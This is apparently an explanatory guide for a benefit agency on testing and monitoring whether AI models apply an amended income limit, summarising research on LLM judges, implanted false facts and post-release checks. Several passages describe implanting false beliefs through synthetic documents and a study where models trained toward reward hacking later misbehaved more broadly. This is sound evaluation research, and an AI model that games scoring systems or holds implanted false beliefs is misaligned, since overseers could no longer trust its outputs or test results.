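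The judges received the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, and in some runs a line from a record of replacements. With a correct record, all four judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 wrong answers, about as many as a simple lookup in the record would catch. The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 replaced standards as still in force. The table shows how many of the 24 corresponding wrong answers each judge caught.

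| Judge | No record | Record says "in force" | Same record, labelled as an unverified note | Same record, with a warning that it is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the faulty record than with no record, even though both documents were still in the prompt. Most of the missed answers passed without comment. Performance also dropped when the researchers deleted a different random half, and when the line read "no replacement recorded", which was true.

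The warning helped three of the judges but brought back false alarms. GPT-5.5 wrongly objected to eight of the 48 standards that a newer document had merely updated, the same number as without a record. With the unqualified record, it objected to none. Shah and colleagues suggest that the judges switched from relying on the record to relying on the texts, instead of weighing the two against each other.

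Suppose the benefit agency's database of amendments omits the June change. The decision model retrieves the $1,500 limit and refuses the applicant with $1,600. A judge model that checks the refusal against the same database will probably accept it, so agreement between the two models is no evidence that the refusal is right. The agency should take the expected answers from the amending act instead. It can also test its judge as the researchers did, by deleting known amendments from the database and counting how many errors the judge still catches.

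The correct answers in the test are as important as the wrong ones because they show how often a judge objects without cause. In a pilot, Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of 48 outdated citations, but it also objected to 43 of the 48 answers that were correct on their date. The judge should also have to name the fault. Without the record, three of the four judges objected to about two in five of the answers that cited the new standard, and none of those objections concerned whether the document was current.

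These results come from one collection of documents, and 33 of the 48 replacements had nearly the same title as the standard they replaced. Of the other 15, Gemma detected two and GPT-5.5 detected 13. The study tested only the replacement of whole documents, but a benefit amendment may change one number in one paragraph.

### Does a model that recites the new rule apply it?

Asking a model for the current income limit tests only whether it can state the limit. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, measured the gap between stating a fact and using it. They fine-tuned six small language models on biomedical and academic facts the models had not known. For example, the models were trained on the facts that a certain gene is expressed in the embryo and that the drug mecasermin targets that gene. They then had to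 say which drug targets genes expressed in the embryo.

The models recalled at least 97% of the separate facts but correctly answered only 5% to 18% of the two-step questions. Dai and colleagues then copied the model's internal representation of the thing named in the question from one layer to another, which raised the score to between 18% and 54%. The models had evidently stored many of the facts in a form their reasoning didn't use. The housing benefit test is also a two-step question, so a model could state the $1,800 limit every time and still fail it. Larger models may do better, but size alone did not close the gap in this study.

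Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, designed a broader set of tests. They implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, a large open model, using prompting, weight editing, or fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents written as if the fact were true. One false fact was that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. To test whether the models used this fact when not asked about it directly, they asked for code for a smart oven, advice on safety in commercial bakeries, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance costs. They also challenged the models by warning them that their training had included something false, asking them to find the errors in a text that agreed with the implanted fact, and having a second model argue against the fact over four turns.

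Prompted and fine-tuned models both used the implanted facts in indirect tasks, but the prompted models often gave them up when challenged. Weight editing did badly throughout. Facts implanted by fine-tuning generally held up, except those that contradicted basic science. One model used a false law of gravity to solve physics problems but identified the same law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it, so a test that asked in only one way would have missed the inconsistency.

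The agency could adapt these tests by asking its model to write the eligibility check for its website, or to advise a recipient on $1,450 whether a job paying another $200 would cost her the benefit. A tester could challenge the model by pasting in an old leaflet and insisting for several turns that the limit is $1,500. The agency should also check that an official text with a later date does change the answer, because a model that keeps to $1,800 whatever the prompt contains may still do so after the next amendment.

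Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to combine the two approaches by training a small model to treat any fact in a marked part of its prompt as its own knowledge. After training on 10,000 facts, the model did this with new facts in 86% of its answers to simple questions, up from 9%. Under repeated challenge, it still abandoned the fact more often than models fine-tuned on that particular fact. The 9% is a poor measure of whether the original model used the facts, because the researchers counted an answer as a failure if it mentioned the prompt as its source, which a benefit agency would want it to do.

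Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for not mentioning the prompt. This raised its scores, but the researchers warn that training against a measure makes the measure less trustworthy. The five-part test would become less trustworthy in the same way if an agency's engineers tuned a model until it passed, so someone other than those engineers should hold back part of the test set.

Passing all these tests may not predict how a model will behave after more training. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) fine-tuned a model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a scoring system) as acceptable. The model then expressed this view when asked directly, in indirect tasks and when challenged. Jose and Stastny also tested whether the view would prevent a known side effect, in which models that learn to reward hack start to misbehave in other ways.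 After further training, the model misbehaved more than models that had never been trained on the documents. Jose and Stastny conclude that such documents can create new associations but do not reliably override old ones.

An income limit is very different from a view about reward hacking, but changing either means overriding something the model has learned. The agency should therefore repeat its tests after any later training, even training unrelated to the rule. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) does this for edited facts, fine-tuning the edited model on another task and then measuring how many edits remain. A changed answer also doesn't prove that the old rule is gone. *Learning When to Withdraw* (2026) tests fine-tuned agents separately on withdrawing conclusions and preserving them, and does not treat a lost behaviour as proof that training erased the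 rule behind it.

### Checks after release

Tests before release cover only the cases that someone thought to include. Four further checks use live claims, and each misses different kinds of errors.

In shadow running, the updated model processes real claims, but officials still see only the old system's output. The benefit program receives about 833 claims a month, 50 of them with incomes between the two limits, so the models should disagree on about 50. If they disagree on far fewer, the update has not taken hold. Disagreements outside that income range suggest side effects. Shadow running misses any error that both models make, such as refusing the linked housing benefit. It is also slow, since 300 affected claims take six months to arrive, and after 1 June officials would receive outdated advice on 50 people each month. The agency should start before the change and enter a June date on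 copies of current claims so that the new limit applies.

In blind re-decision, an official decides a sample of claims again without seeing the model's output or the original decision. This is the only one of the four checks that reliably finds wrongful approvals, because it doesn't depend on a complaint or on a difference between two models. However, officials may also be using the old rule and so agree with a stale model, so a lawyer should read some of the agreements as well as all the disagreements. The sample must also include plenty of affected claims. If an official re-decides all 50 affected claims from one month and agrees with every outcome, the upper bound on the rate of disagreement is still 6%.

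The agency should look at claims with incomes between the old and new limits. The grant rate for these claims should jump from almost zero to almost 100%, which would be obvious within weeks. The overall grant rate is easy to monitor, but it would change much less. Suppose it was 50% before the change and should rise to 56%. With 833 claims a month, chance alone can move the monthly rate by about 3.4 percentage points in either direction, so the agency couldn't reliably distinguish a complete update from one that reached half of the affected people.

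Suppose a higher limit applies to claims made from 1 June, and the agency tracks claims that qualify only under that limit. It should plot them by the date that determines which rule applies, here the date of the claim. Approvals should begin with claims made on 1 June. If they also rise for claims made in May but decided later, the model is applying the new limit too early. Grant rates can mislead when the mix of applicants changes, for instance because people postpone their claims until the higher limit starts. They also don't show whether someone who was rightly approved was paid the wrong amount. When the new rule is a vague standard, nobody knows in advance how far the rate should move.

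Reversals on appeal are the last evidence to arrive. If a claim takes four months to decide and an appeal takes eight, the first reversals come a year after the change. They also miss many errors, because people rarely appeal against decisions in their favour and many who are wrongly refused don't appeal either. Reversals are useless if nobody acts on them, as when Meta reversed 210 removals of the Colombian police cartoon but left the image in its bank. A low reversal rate can also mean that reviewers are missing errors. *AR-Bench* (2026), a test of whether AI can find errors in judgments, reports that appeals in China rose by 65.8% between 2015 and 2024 and warns that heavier workloads may make review less thorough. The agency should count reversals separately for each provision, because 20 reversals involving the income limit would hardly show in a total of several thousand appeals.

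### Sign-off and records

Engineers can report whether a model passes a test, but they shouldn't decide what counts as the right answer. For the income limit, the lawyer responsible for the benefit should approve the expected outcomes and the date that determines which limit applies. Ideally before anyone has seen the results, the manager who answers for the decisions should state in writing how many errors the agency will accept on each of the five kinds of case. Someone who didn't train the model should run the tests, and the manager should then approve the release. Shah and colleagues similarly recorded their hypotheses, and how they would interpret each outcome, before the main runs.

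The record should contain the old and new texts of the rule, the transitional rule, the test cases with their expected reasons, and the results for each kind of case, including the failures the manager accepted. It also has to identify the exact system the agency tested. For a language model, that means the model's version, the prompt, and the collection of texts it searched, since changing any of them can alter decisions. If offices switch on different dates, the record must include each date.

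One official, usually the head of the benefit program, should be responsible for this record and reopen it whenever the rule, the model or the database changes. The agency should keep the old model and its records for as long as anyone can appeal a decision made with it. A claimant refused in May might not get a hearing until the following year, and the tribunal will need to know which limit the system applied to her claim.
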